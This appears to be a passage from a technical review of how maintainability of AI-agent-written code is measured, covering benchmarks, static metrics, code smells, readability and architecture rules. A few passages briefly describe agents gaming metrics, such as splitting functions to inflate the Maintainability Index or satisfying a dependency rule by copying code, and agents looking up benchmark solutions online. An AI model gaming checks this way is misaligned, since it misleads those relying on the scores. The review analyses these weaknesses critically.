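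Comparing the two reviews does not reveal a trend either. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average in the March study and more than 500 in the August 2025 review, and a longer patch gives a reviewer more to object to. The August reviewers also counted missing tests and documentation as faults, while the March reviewers had instructions to overlook missing tests.

### Whole programs

Agents now also write entire programs, with no existing design to follow. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to produce 10 mobile, web and utility projects from detailed descriptions, with a person guiding the agent feature by feature. The projects averaged 16,965 lines of code in 114 files. The researchers checked the programs by hand against the descriptions and rated their functional correctness at 91% on average.

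They then used two static analysis tools, which inspect source code without running it. CodeScene found 1,305 design issues and SonarQube found 3,193, or about 8 and 19 per thousand lines. The most common issues included duplicated code and functions that were too complicated or too long. They concluded that such projects need careful review by experienced developers.

These counts are weaker evidence than their size suggests. The study covered only generated projects, so it does not show whether human teams would have left fewer issues in programs of the same size. The researchers also discarded 1,612 of SonarQube's warnings as false positives after checking them by hand. Only 133 issues appeared in both tools' results, about a tenth of CodeScene's total, so the amount of bad design a study finds depends heavily on its choice of tool.

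*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini at Anthropic, describes a larger program that agents wrote with almost no human supervision. Carlini set 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a C compiler. They wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions and for just under $20,000 in fees. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

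Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback that steered the agents, but he also had agents work on the code's structure. He had noticed that language models often reimplement functions the program already has, so he had one agent merge duplicates. Another criticised the design as a Rust programmer would and reorganised the code. He still judged the resulting code "reasonable" but nowhere near what an expert Rust programmer might produce.

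Near the end of the project, the agents often broke existing functions when they added new ones. Carlini added an automatic pipeline and stricter rules to prevent this, but breakage remained common, and he took this as a sign that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. The breakage is also consistent with Lehman's law of increasing complexity, since each change to a deteriorating structure is harder to make safely. But Carlini had no second team for comparison, and the parts of a compiler depend on one another so closely that human programmers also break existing functions when they change one.

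*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises a more favourable review by a second expert, Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project and the Swift language. It reports that Lattner was generally impressed. The two verdicts are compatible, because code can be impressive for a team of unsupervised agents and still fall short of an expert's. Calling code "good" in a review therefore means little unless the reviewer names the standard of comparison.

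### A benchmark built from maintainers' standards

Having maintainers read every patch from every new model is too slow and expensive. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that records their judgement once, in advance. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for 36 projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. For every task, they listed the criteria a patch must meet before they would merge it.

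FrontierCode combines several graders. Ordinary tests check behaviour, and shell commands check that the project still builds and follows its formatting rules. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, since a test that passes there does not detect the problem. A scope check limits which files a patch may change and how much it may add. A language model assesses readability and design by comparing the patch with a written criterion.

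One of the tasks gives a real example of two programs that behave alike. The agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream (the channel programs use for error messages), and use it throughout a C++ project. The maintainer wanted every line of a multi-line warning to go through the function, but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the rest directly to the stream.

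Both versions print the same text in the same place. If a programmer later redirects `LOG_WARNING` to a file, the agent's version will put the first line of each multi-line warning in the file and leave the rest on the screen. The maintainer made this criterion a blocker, so a patch that fails it scores zero for the whole task. Someone who thought such a redirection unlikely might have made it a minor deduction instead. The task description never mentions multi-line warnings, but Lu and colleagues intend agents to infer such preferences, as a human contributor would have to.

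The task writers guarded against arbitrary criteria. Each had to try to pass the grader with a deliberately bad solution, then write a valid solution that differed from the standard one to see whether the grader would wrongly reject it. They also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores ranked them correctly. Lu and colleagues claim an 81% improvement in accuracy over older benchmarks, but they describe the figure in one place as a reduction in false positives and in another as a reduction in all misclassifications. Their employer sells a coding agent, Devin, and keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders cannot easily check the claim.

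A patch that clears every blocker scores the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. In the June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. A score therefore depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the model. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of the benchmark, notes that the next version gave zero to runs in which the agent had looked up a solution on the internet. METR had the same problem in its 2025 review and excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

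Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, introduced harder tasks from more projects. The reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. Current models, each at its best setting, scored as follows:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | −9.1 |
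| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | −22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | −26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | −24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | −26.5 |

A score of 45.5% does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the patches. Half of the attempts could have cleared every blocker and then earned 91% of the available weight, or 65% could have cleared them and earned 70%. A low score does not necessarily mean poor maintainability either, because behavioural faults also reduce an attempt's score to zero. Version 2.0 puts extra emphasis on what Cognition calls thoroughness, such as finding a second copy of a bug when the user reported only one. This is a requirement for correct behaviour, and a test can check it once somebody knows where the second copy is.

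FrontierCode covers models released long after the March 2026 review. Its scores suggest that even the best of them often produce work that falls short of what maintainers ask for, although no maintainer reads the individual patches. Its standard is also stricter than everyday practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because audits kept finding subtle errors in the merged code. In one case, an auditing agent found a vulnerability in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the project's maintainers.

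## Static analysis and code metrics as stand-ins for maintainability

Judging code with static analysis takes much less work than grading it against criteria that maintainers write by hand for each task, as in FrontierCode. A tool can process a whole project quickly, without tests or reviewers, and gives the same numbers every time. Most static code metrics are older than coding agents, so researchers have been able to compare them with what happened when people read and changed real code.

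### Counting decisions

Thomas McCabe published the best-known measure, cyclomatic complexity, in 1976. It treats a function as a graph, with a node for each step and an edge for each possible move from one step to the next. If the graph has *N* nodes and *E* edges, the complexity is

*CC* = *E* − *N* + 2.

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of linearly independent paths through a function, which in ordinary code equals the number of decisions plus one. The two functions below both compute the online shop's shipping fee. The first has the rule written out, and the second searches a table of weight limits and fees, whose last row has no upper limit.

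```
def fee_written_out(weight):
    if weight <= 1:
        return 5
    if weight <= 5:
        return 9
    return 15

def fee_from_table(weight):
    for limit, fee in BANDS:
        if weight <= limit:
            return fee
```

The first function has six nodes (two conditions, three return statements and an exit) and seven edges, so its complexity is 7 − 6 + 2 = 3. The second has two decisions, a loop and a condition, so its complexity is also 3. The copied version of the shop's program contains the first function four times, and each copy scores 3. Complexity per function is therefore the same for the design that needs four edits and the design that needs one.

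SonarSource, the company behind SonarQube, introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 to better estimate the effort of reading code. A function gets one point for each structure that interrupts the straight-line flow, such as a condition or a loop, and an extra point for each level of nesting around that structure. The written-out function scores 2. The table function scores 3, because its loop adds one point and the condition inside the loop adds two. The table design is easier to change, but it scores worse if the tool reports an average per function. It scores better if the tool reports a total for the program, because the four copies of the written-out function total 8 points.

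### Halstead volume and the Maintainability Index

Maurice Halstead's measures, from 1977, count symbols instead of decisions. Operators are symbols such as `+` and `=`, and operands are variables and constants. If a piece of code contains *n* operators and operands in total, of which *η* are distinct, its volume is

*V* = *n* log₂ *η*.

The two lines `subtotal = price * count` and `total = subtotal + fee` contain ten symbols, eight of them distinct, so *V* = 10 × log₂ 8 = 30. A programmer could reuse one variable and write `total = price * count` followed by `total = total + fee`. Only seven of the ten symbols are then distinct, and the volume falls to about 28.1. The code now looks slightly simpler by Halstead's measure, although `total` means two different things on consecutive lines, a practice that some tools flag as a design fault.

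The original Maintainability Index combines volume with cyclomatic complexity and the number of lines of code (*LOC*):

*MI* = 171 − 5.2 ln(*V*) − 0.23 *CC* − 16.2 ln(*LOC*).

A higher score is supposed to mean code that is easier to maintain. A function with a volume of 1,000, a complexity of 10 and 50 lines scores

171 − 35.9 − 2.3 − 63.4 ≈ 69.

Now cut the function into two halves, each with a volume of 500, a complexity of 5 and 25 lines. Each half scores

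171 − 32.3 − 1.2 − 52.1 ≈ 85.

The average has risen by 16 points. About 11 of them come from the line count alone, because halving *LOC* always adds 16.2 × ln 2 ≈ 11.2. (In practice the second function would need a header of its own, and one half would have a complexity of 6, but this barely changes the result.)

The cut helps if the first half read an order from a file and the second half priced it, because a programmer can now change the pricing without looking at the file format. But the formula gives the same 16 points for a cut in the middle of a calculation, where the first half has to pass eight variables to the second. Anyone who changes that calculation must read both functions and keep them consistent, which is more work than before. Cutting each half again would add at least another 14.8 points. An agent rewarded for the index could collect these points without improving the code.

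The Maintainability Index has also given misleading results for generated code. Kadam cites the MaintainCoder experiment, which changed the requirements after models had written their programs. The index and cyclomatic complexity moved in opposite directions, and some multi-agent systems produced code that scored high on the index but became less correct once the requirements changed.

### Duplicates, smells and minutes of debt

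Duplicate detectors search for matching sequences of symbols. They ignore matches below a minimum length, because short ones, such as two similar loops, are common. For most languages, SonarQube's default minimum is 100 matching symbols spread over at least ten lines. The shop's written-out fee function is much shorter than that, so the tool would not report the four copies.

The copies that a detector does find may be harmless. In *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues cite a study of two Java programs in which only 36% of the duplicated code needed consistent changes. They also cite a study in which academic experts judged some of the copies in two open-source programs to be beneficial. A duplication percentage counts all copies alike, including those that are better maintained separately.

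Code smells are patterns that suggest a design problem. A God Class, for example, controls much of the processing in a program. A method with Feature Envy mostly uses another class's data, and Shotgun Surgery means that one change requires small edits in many places. Tools detect these patterns with rules, which often set thresholds on simpler metrics. Lefever, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Consensus Among Technical Debt Detection Tools*, counted 377 smell rules for Java in SonarQube alone.

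SonarQube assigns each rule an estimated repair time and reports the total for all violations as technical debt. It divides this total by the estimated time needed to write the program, by default 30 minutes per line, and gives the best grade, A, if the ratio is at most 5%. A program of 10,000 lines therefore counts as 5,000 hours of work, so it can need 250 hours of repairs and still get an A. SonarQube gave an A to all ten projects that Lefever and colleagues examined, although the projects' modularity scores from another tool ranged from 52% to 94%.

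Repair time is also the wrong measure for estimating the effort of future changes. *Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022) points out that the burden of technical debt is the extra development work that poor code causes, which is like interest on the debt, while repair time is like the principal. Suppose that merging the shop's four fee functions would take 20 minutes. That estimate is the same whether the carrier changes its limits every month or the shop plans to delete the program next week, but the shop would gain much from the repair only in the first case.

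### Metrics and understanding

Programmers have to understand code before they can change it. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019) tested 121 metrics against people's understanding of 50 Java methods. Most of the metrics, including cyclomatic complexity, line counts and indentation, described the code itself. Eleven described its documentation, and five described the reader's experience.

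The researchers recruited 63 people, of whom 38 were bachelor's students and 13 professional developers. Each participant received up to eight methods and could follow links to other code or search the web. After clicking a button to say they understood a method, participants could no longer see it and had to answer three questions about what a name in the method meant, what a call to another part of the program was for, and why the method used an external component. The study produced 444 evaluations.

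After removing metrics that nearly duplicated one another, the researchers compared the remaining 73 with five outcomes, such as the share of correct answers and the time taken. They used Kendall's τ, a correlation that depends only on rank order. For 51 of the metrics, no correlation reached 0.1 in absolute value, and the strongest correlations overall were about 0.16. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.16 means that the metric puts a random pair of evaluations in the right order 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In one of the strongest correlations, participants unexpectedly gave fewer correct answers about methods whose text was more coherent. Models that combined many metrics did somewhat better but were still too inaccurate for practical use.

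These correlations understate how well a metric might predict average readers' understanding. Participants' scores for the same method varied about as much as one participant's scores for different methods. A code metric has the same value for every reader, so even a perfect one would correlate only moderately with individual scores. The methods were also short, and nobody had to modify them. The study is good evidence against using one of these metrics to predict whether a given programmer will understand a given function, but it doesn't show whether large differences in complexity matter across a whole program.

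*A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* repeated an earlier experiment on the same source code, with bachelor's students from a different country instead of master's students. The first experiment had identified some code characteristics that seemed to affect understandability, but the second did not confirm them. Cognitive complexity has better support. Kadam reports a meta-analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 code snippets, in which the measure correlated with reading time and with how understandable people thought the code was, but the results were mixed for whether people had understood it correctly.

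### Four systems built to one specification

Sjøberg and colleagues were able to study maintenance effort directly because four contractors had independently built the same web-based information system. The four versions met the same requirements but ranged in cost from €18,000 to €61,000 and in size from about 5,000 to 27,000 lines of Java. After two years in use, all four needed changes to run on a new platform, and users had asked for a new reporting feature.

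The researchers hired six professional developers, who each carried out the same three tasks on two of the four systems. A plug-in in the programming environment recorded how many seconds they spent on each file. The researchers then tested whether 12 kinds of code smell, detected before the work began, predicted that time. Their regression models also controlled for the developer, the system, and whether it was the developer's first or second round.

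| Predictors added to developer, system and round | Share of variation in effort explained (adjusted *R*²) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| 12 smells | 0.36 |
| File size | 0.38 |
| 12 smells and file size | 0.42 |
| File size and number of changes | 0.58 |
| 12 smells, file size and number of changes | 0.58 |

File size alone explained slightly more of the variation in effort than all 12 smells together. Once the model included file size and the number of changes to the file, adding the smells did not improve it. Feature Envy had looked like the most reliable predictor of extra effort, but its coefficient fell from 0.72 to 0.37 when file size was included, and to 0.02 when the number of changes was also included. Refused Bequest, in which a class ignores much of what it inherits from a more general one, was associated with less effort. In the full model, doubling a file's length increased the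 time spent on it by about half (2^0.58 ≈ 1.5).

The researchers concluded that reducing code size may save more effort than removing smells. This conclusion depends partly on their choice of controls, which included the number of changes. They counted the changes while the developers were working, so bad design could itself have raised the count. If a smell causes a developer to get an edit wrong and try again, a model that holds the number of changes constant underestimates the harm. The model that includes only smells and file size avoids this problem, but it also provides only weak evidence that smells increase effort. With 12 smells tested, a strict correction for multiple comparisons requires a *p*-value below about 0.004, and Feature Envy's was 0.041. The association between Refused Bequest and lower effort does not meet this standard either.

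With six developers, the study could easily have missed moderate effects. Developers also approached the same job differently: on the first system, one spent 73% of the time modifying existing files, while another spent 21% on this and 75% writing new ones. New files had no smells beforehand, so the regression cannot show whether poor existing code led anyone to write new files instead. Effort fell by about 40% on average from the first system to the second because developers had become familiar with the job, which no property of the source code could predict.

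### Confounding by size

Size creates a misleading correlation whenever it affects both the metric and the outcome. Suppose that every file has one bug per 100 lines and one smell warning per 50 lines, whatever its quality. A file of 1,000 lines then has 10 bugs and 20 warnings, while a file of 100 lines has one bug and two warnings. Warnings predict bugs perfectly, but they add no information beyond the line count. In the four Java systems, Sjøberg and colleagues found that files with smells were on average twice as long as files without them.

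Adjusting for size can also remove some of the real effect of a design fault. Copied code makes a file longer, so if the copies cause extra work, some of that work will appear in the statistics as an effect of length. The same problem arises with a God Class, which is large almost by definition. The adjustment shows whether a metric adds anything to a line count. That is the right test for a tool that somebody has to buy and run, but a metric can fail it even if the underlying design fault causes a lot of extra work.

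Lefever and colleagues compared six tools on 14,795 files from ten open-source Java projects, using lists of the 20 worst files in each project according to each measure. For complexity, lists from different tools shared 10.6 to 13.5 files on average. When the researchers divided each score by the file's length, the lists shared 1.0 to 2.9. Random lists would have shared about 0.4, so some agreement remained, but much of the original agreement arose because the tools ranked the same long files among the worst.

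Some of the disagreement was over basic measurements. Three tools reported 5,991, 6,301 and 13,533 lines of code for one file, which had only 7,631 lines of text. One tool gave files without branches a complexity of 0, although the minimum for a function under McCabe's definition is 1. An earlier comparison by Kashif and colleagues also found that CodeScene and SonarQube had few issues in common. A statement such as "the agent's code has a complexity of 14" therefore needs to include the name and version of the tool that produced the number.

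The researchers also compared the measures with each project's history. As signs of maintenance effort, they used the number of changes and bug fixes to each file and the number of lines involved. File size correlated with the number of changes at 0.5 or more in seven of the ten projects, and SonarQube's issue count did so in five. After they adjusted for size, no measure that used only the source code reached 0.5 in any project. The best remaining measure, which flags files that repeatedly change together although the code contains no dependency between them, reached 0.5 in five projects.

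This comparison favours measures based on history, because they use past changes to predict the number of changes over the same period. Lefever and colleagues reply that a simple count of files changing together did less well, and that their best measure also correlated with bug fixes, which are not part of its definition. Some of them had developed the tool that produces this measure. The number of changes is also an imperfect outcome measure. Developers may change a file often because customers keep requesting features there, and may leave a terrible file alone because they are afraid to change it.

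Research that includes AI-written code reaches similar conclusions. Kadam cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions in which complexity metrics carried little information after adjustment for size. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that such metrics mostly failed to explain why agents had more trouble building on other agents' code. The erosion and verbosity measures that researchers use to track how agents' code changes over time also count complexity and length, so they need the same caution.

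### The case for Code Health

Tornhill and Borg present the most favourable evidence for a code metric. They studied CodeScene's Code Health, a score from 1 to 10 that combines general maintainability rules with design smells such as God Classes and duplicated code. CodeScene labels files scoring at least 8 as healthy, those below 4 as alert, and those in between as warning. Their data came from 39 commercial codebases in 14 programming languages, with 6 to 12 months of records from Jira, a system for tracking tasks and bugs.

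| | Healthy | Warning | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 27,352 | 3,035 | 350 |
| Average defects per file | 0.25 | 0.94 | 3.70 |
| Average time to resolve an issue (hours) | 130 | 232 | 292 |
| Average of each file's longest time (hours) | 252 | 567 | 2,166 |

Alert files had about 15 times as many defects as healthy ones. Issues in alert files took 124% longer to resolve on average, and the longest resolution times were about nine times those for healthy files. Tornhill and Borg conclude that good code lets developers work twice as fast and gives a business an "unmistakably clear" advantage.

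Tornhill works for CodeScene, which sells the tool, and the codebases belong to CodeScene customers who agreed to take part. Borg works at a research institute and a university. The Code Health formula is proprietary, so outsiders cannot compute the score independently. The researchers kept their criteria for selecting codebases confidential, but they published the anonymised data, so outsiders can rerun the analysis.

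The defect figures are the least convincing because they count defects per file without adjusting for length. If alert files are ten times as long as healthy ones, which is plausible for files full of God Classes, they have only 1.5 times as many defects per line. The researchers checked the influence of size on time, but not on defects. The time to resolve an issue had a correlation of only 0.13 with the number of added lines, compared with −0.58 for Code Health. This is some evidence that the score measures more than length, although added lines are a poor substitute for total file length.

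Besides poor quality, the number of bug fixes could explain the ninefold difference in longest times. Alert files needed many more fixes, and the longest of twenty delays will usually exceed the longest of two, even if all the delays come from the same distribution.

The average times are harder to dismiss, but they are still imprecise because the method measures from a change of status in Jira, or from the previous commit, to the next commit. An average of 130 hours for healthy code presumably includes nights, weekends and waiting. Every file in a commit also gets the same time, so a healthy file can be assigned a delay caused by an unhealthy one. This probably makes the gap between healthy and unhealthy code look smaller than it is. On the other hand, the most difficult part of a product may have both the worst scores and the slowest work because the problem is hard, and rewriting the code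 would not make the problem easier. Tornhill and Borg acknowledge that confounding is possible and that they have not established the direction of causation.

*Code Red* conflicts less with the results of Sjøberg and colleagues than it appears to from the headline numbers. Smells also predicted effort in their four Java systems before adjustment for size. The two studies also support different uses. Alert files made up about 1% of the files in *Code Red* but had about 12% of the defects, so a manager deciding where to send reviewers would do well to start with those files. A grader has to compare two solutions to the same task, which may be similar in length, and neither study shows that the solution with the better score will be easier to change.

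### What readability models measure

Readability models are trained to match people's opinions of code instead of being built from a preset formula. Scalabrino et al. (2018) describe the usual method, which is to measure features such as line length and the number of blank lines, then train a classifier to label code as readable or unreadable. Buse and Weimer built an early model from 100 short snippets and the judgements of 120 people. Later researchers added visual features such as the alignment of symbols, and textual ones such as whether comments use the same words as the code.

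Such a model can detect cramped layout, very long lines and cryptic abbreviations, all of which affect how people feel about code. Maximum line length was the most important feature in Buse and Weimer's model. In the 2019 experiment, it was also one of the two metrics most closely related to whether participants thought they understood a method. But the correlation was only −0.13, and people who think they understand code may still answer questions about it incorrectly.

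Scalabrino and colleagues give an example of four short lines that fetch a web cookie and add it to a request. The names are clear, and the code would score well on every readability model. But a programmer who does not know the library cannot tell whether `getCookie(url)` might return nothing, raise an error or have a side effect. That information is in the library's documentation or source code, which these models do not take as input.

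Misleading names cause a similar problem. A function called `is_expired` that also deletes expired records will score well under a model that rewards short names made of ordinary words, but a programmer who calls it to display a warning will lose data. A reader can detect the fault only by comparing the name with what the function does.

Language models can make that comparison, so researchers have tried them as judges of readability. Kadam reports that on one benchmark, the judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with human ratings for Java and 0.02 for Python, while a conventional readability model reached 0.31 for Java. In another study, superficial edits such as renaming variables or adding comments shifted every judge's scores. Conventional models' scores also had only a limited correlation with developers' ratings of AI-generated Java, perhaps because those models were trained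 on human-written code.

A wrong abstraction is harder to detect than a wrong name, because all the code may be clear and correct. Suppose the online shop also sells gift wrapping, at prices that happen to match the shipping fees in every weight band. A programmer deletes the gift-wrapping function and calls the shipping function instead. The program is now shorter, has less duplication and is just as readable. When the carrier lowers its limit from 5 kg to 4 kg, the price of wrapping a 4.5 kg parcel rises from $9 to $15. To prevent this, the programmer needed to know that the prices matched by coincidence, which wasn't recorded in the source code.

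## Measuring and enforcing architecture

The gift-wrapping mistake is an architectural fault. It makes one part of the program depend on another, although the two will change for different reasons. Programmers still reason about such faults much as Parnas did in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), where he compared two designs for the same small program.

### One index, two designs

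The program produces a keyword index from a list of lines. It forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, then prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. From the line "tests miss flaws" it prints "flaws tests miss", "miss flaws tests" and "tests miss flaws", so a reader can find the line under any of its words.

The flowchart version has one module for each step (input, rotation, sorting and output) and a master control module that runs them in order. The input module packs the text into memory, four characters to a machine word, and the later modules read that memory directly. Small experiments suggested to Parnas that most programmers would propose roughly this design.

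The information-hiding version adds a line storage module, which alone contains the details of how the program stores text. Other modules get text by calling its functions. For example, `CHAR(r,w,c)` returns character *c* of word *w* in line *r*. Parnas listed five design decisions that were likely to change and worked out which modules a programmer would have to edit for each.

| Decision that changes | Flowchart version | Information-hiding version |
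|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters to a machine word | Every module | Line storage |
| Storing an index of the rotations instead of their full text | Rotation, sorting, output | Rotation |
| Sorting everything once, before output begins | Sorting, output | Sorting |

Both versions print the same index. Parnas noted that they could even translate into identical machine code, because they differ in how programmers divide the source text.

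Information hiding is the principle that each module should hide a design decision from the others and reveal as little as possible about how it works. Coupling is how much modules rely on one another's details, and cohesion is how well the contents of one module belong together. The flowchart version has high coupling because every module relies on the storage format. In the other version, the modules rely only on function names and parameters, and the line storage module is cohesive because it contains everything to do with storing text. Low coupling is not enough by itself, because a program with all its code in one module has no coupling between modules.

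Parnas found a fault in his own design. His rotation module guaranteed that the rotations would come in a particular order, which ruled out a version that generates them alphabetically so that no later sorting is needed. He also warned that frequent calls between modules could slow the program unless a tool inserted the called code in place.

Parnas's comparison rests on one example and five changes he chose himself. Other changes would favour neither version. For example, if the index had to show a page number for each line, the programmer would need to edit input, storage and output in both. Parnas also called it a subjective judgment that the information-hiding version is easier to understand. The program was small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two.

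### Propagation cost

Researchers have tried to replace such case-by-case reasoning with a number. They begin with a dependency matrix, also called a design structure matrix, which has a row and a column for each module and a 1 wherever the row's module depends on the column's. If A depends on B and B depends on C, a change to C can force a change to B and then to A, so indirect dependencies count too. For a matrix *M* of *n* modules, let *V*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the entry in row *i* and column *j* of

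*I* + *M* + *M*² + … + *M*ⁿ⁻¹

is greater than zero, and 0 otherwise. The identity matrix *I* counts each module as reaching itself, and *M*² adds the dependencies that pass through one other module. The propagation cost is the share of module pairs in which a change to one can reach the other:

propagation cost = (sum of all *V*ᵢⱼ) / *n*².

Suppose that A depends on B, B on C, and C on D. The matrix *V* is then

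| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

and the propagation cost is 10/16, or 62.5%. If A, B and C each depend only on D, the cost is 7/16, or 43.75%. Both designs have three direct dependencies, so the difference comes entirely from the indirect ones. A single careless dependency can make a large difference. If a programmer makes D depend on A, the chain becomes a loop in which every module can affect every other, and its cost rises to 100%.

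MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2005), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, used dependency matrices to compare the Linux operating system with the Mozilla web browser, which had begun as a commercial product. Linux was more modular than the first version of Mozilla. Mozilla's developers then reorganised their code to make it more modular, and it surpassed both its predecessor and a comparable version of Linux. The researchers concluded that deliberate effort can loosen a tightly coupled design. *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2008) found that the potential for a change in one component to spread to others differed between products by up to a factor of eight.

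Such comparisons need versions of similar size. Four modules with no dependencies have a propagation cost of 25%, because each reaches itself, while a hundred such modules have 1%. The result also depends on what counts as a dependency. In Parnas's flowchart version, only master control calls other modules, so a matrix of calls gives 9/25, or 36%. The information-hiding version has more calls between modules and gets 18/36, or 50%, so the flowchart version scores better even though it is harder to change. If the matrix also records which modules read data that another module wrote, the flowchart version rises to 15/25, or 60%.

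That corrects the order, but a ten-point gap understates the difference between editing every module and editing one. The calculation treats the output module as exposed to any change in line storage, although `CHAR` protects it from changes to the storage format. Propagation cost measures how far a change could spread if no interface stopped it.

Duplicated code causes the opposite error. In the shipping-fee program with four copies of the rule, the basket, checkout, invoice and refund form do not depend on one another, so the propagation cost is 4/16, or 25%. Moving the rule into a shared table adds a module on which all four depend, which raises the propagation cost to 9/25, or 36%. The program therefore scores better when changing the rule takes four edits than when it takes one. The link between the copies appears only in the project's history, where their files repeatedly change together.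 Lefever and colleagues' best measure flags this pattern.

### Rules that run with the tests

A team that has already chosen its boundaries can enforce them directly. ArchUnit, a library for Java, lets programmers write an architecture rule as a test. The following rule forbids the billing module to use the user interface:

```
noClasses().that().resideInAPackage("..billing..")
    .should().dependOnClassesThat().resideInAPackage("..ui..")
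    .check(classes);
```

ArchUnit reads the compiled program without running it and finds which classes use which others. If a rule forbids billing classes from using user-interface classes and one does, the test fails and the error message identifies the class. The rule runs alongside the behavioural tests after every change, so it can stop a forbidden dependency the day somebody adds it. A coding agent gets the same error message as a person and can try to fix the fault before submitting its work.

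Somebody must choose the right boundary before a rule can enforce it. In Parnas's flowchart version, the input, rotation, sorting and output modules do not need to import one another, because they communicate through shared memory. The code would pass a rule forbidding imports between them, but changing the storage format would still mean editing every module. Import rules mainly enforce hierarchy, in which dependencies run in one direction, and Parnas warned that people easily confuse the benefits of hierarchy with those of a good decomposition.

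Code can also satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose. If billing needs a price-formatting function from the user interface, a programmer can satisfy the rule above by copying the function into billing. This removes the forbidden import, but the two copies must now change together.

The checks in *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026), a study of agents that write web servers, leave similar gaps. Some tasks required four layers: request handlers, services containing the business logic, data access, and data models. The instructions said that each layer must depend only on the layer below it and that other code must reach the data through the services. The automated check required separate directories for at least three of the layers and rejected code in which a lower layer imported a higher one. A request handler that skips the services and imports the data-access code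 directly breaks the written rule but passes this check. *Constraint decay* also points out that an agent told to use a particular database library could import it and then write raw database queries anyway.

### Rules that agents have to infer

Most projects never write down all their design rules. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to recover them from developers' discussions of pull requests. They used language models to extract design advice and check whether the developers had adopted it. Human annotators reviewed 2,458 proposed links between a design rule and an issue, and kept 1,787. The resulting benchmark, SWE-Shield, covers 495 issues in six projects, drawn from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro.

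Seven combinations of agent and model attempted the issues without receiving the constraints. Three language models then judged, by majority vote, whether each patch satisfied a constraint, violated it or did not involve it. Four of the results follow.

| Agent and model | Source of issues | Passed the tests | Passed and met every applicable constraint | Violated at least one constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
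| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | Verified | 77% | 35% | 36% |
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 74% | 30% | 37% |
| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | Verified | 70% | 26% | 43% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pro | 43% | 23% | 37% |

In each of the seven combinations, between 35% and 53% of the patches that passed the tests also met every constraint that applied to them. The rest include patches to which no constraint applied, so not all of them were violations. Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant association between passing the tests and meeting the constraints in any combination, and Cramér's *V*, which measures the strength of association from 0 to 1, never exceeded 0.12.

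Many of these constraints go beyond architecture, and tests could check some of them. For example, a constraint from the web framework Django requires a file-locking function to catch only `BlockingIOError`. An agent's patch caught every operating-system error, which could hide unrelated faults. A test that triggered a different error would have caught this mistake. The results therefore include both structural faults and behavioural faults that the existing tests missed, as did METR's review of pull requests.

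The violation rates are also approximate. Two human experts who checked a sample of the judges' verdicts agreed with 80.8% of them. The study gives no violation rate for human-written patches, although the researchers noticed that some developer-approved patches also broke relevant constraints. Without that baseline, a rate of 36% does not show that agents follow a project's conventions less often than its own contributors do.

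*SWE-Gate*, another benchmark, uses executable tests to check whether patches meet a project's constraints. In a blog post about the benchmark, Vaughan (2026) reports that 221 of the 644 patches that passed the functional tests (34.3%) failed the constraint tests. The best of the four models, GPT-5.5, passed the functional tests on 74.9% of tasks and both kinds of test on 52.8%.

Vaughan also lists a "constraint pass rate" for each model. GPT-4o-mini scores 46.4% on constraints and 9.2% on function, and Vaughan infers that it is better at following conventions than at fixing bugs. The numbers do not support this, because they all fit a benchmark of 303 tasks in which the constraint rate covers only patches that had already passed the functional tests. GPT-4o-mini's 46.4% would then be 13 of the 28 patches that passed those tests, and it would not measure how well the model followed conventions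 in the 275 tasks where its code did not work.

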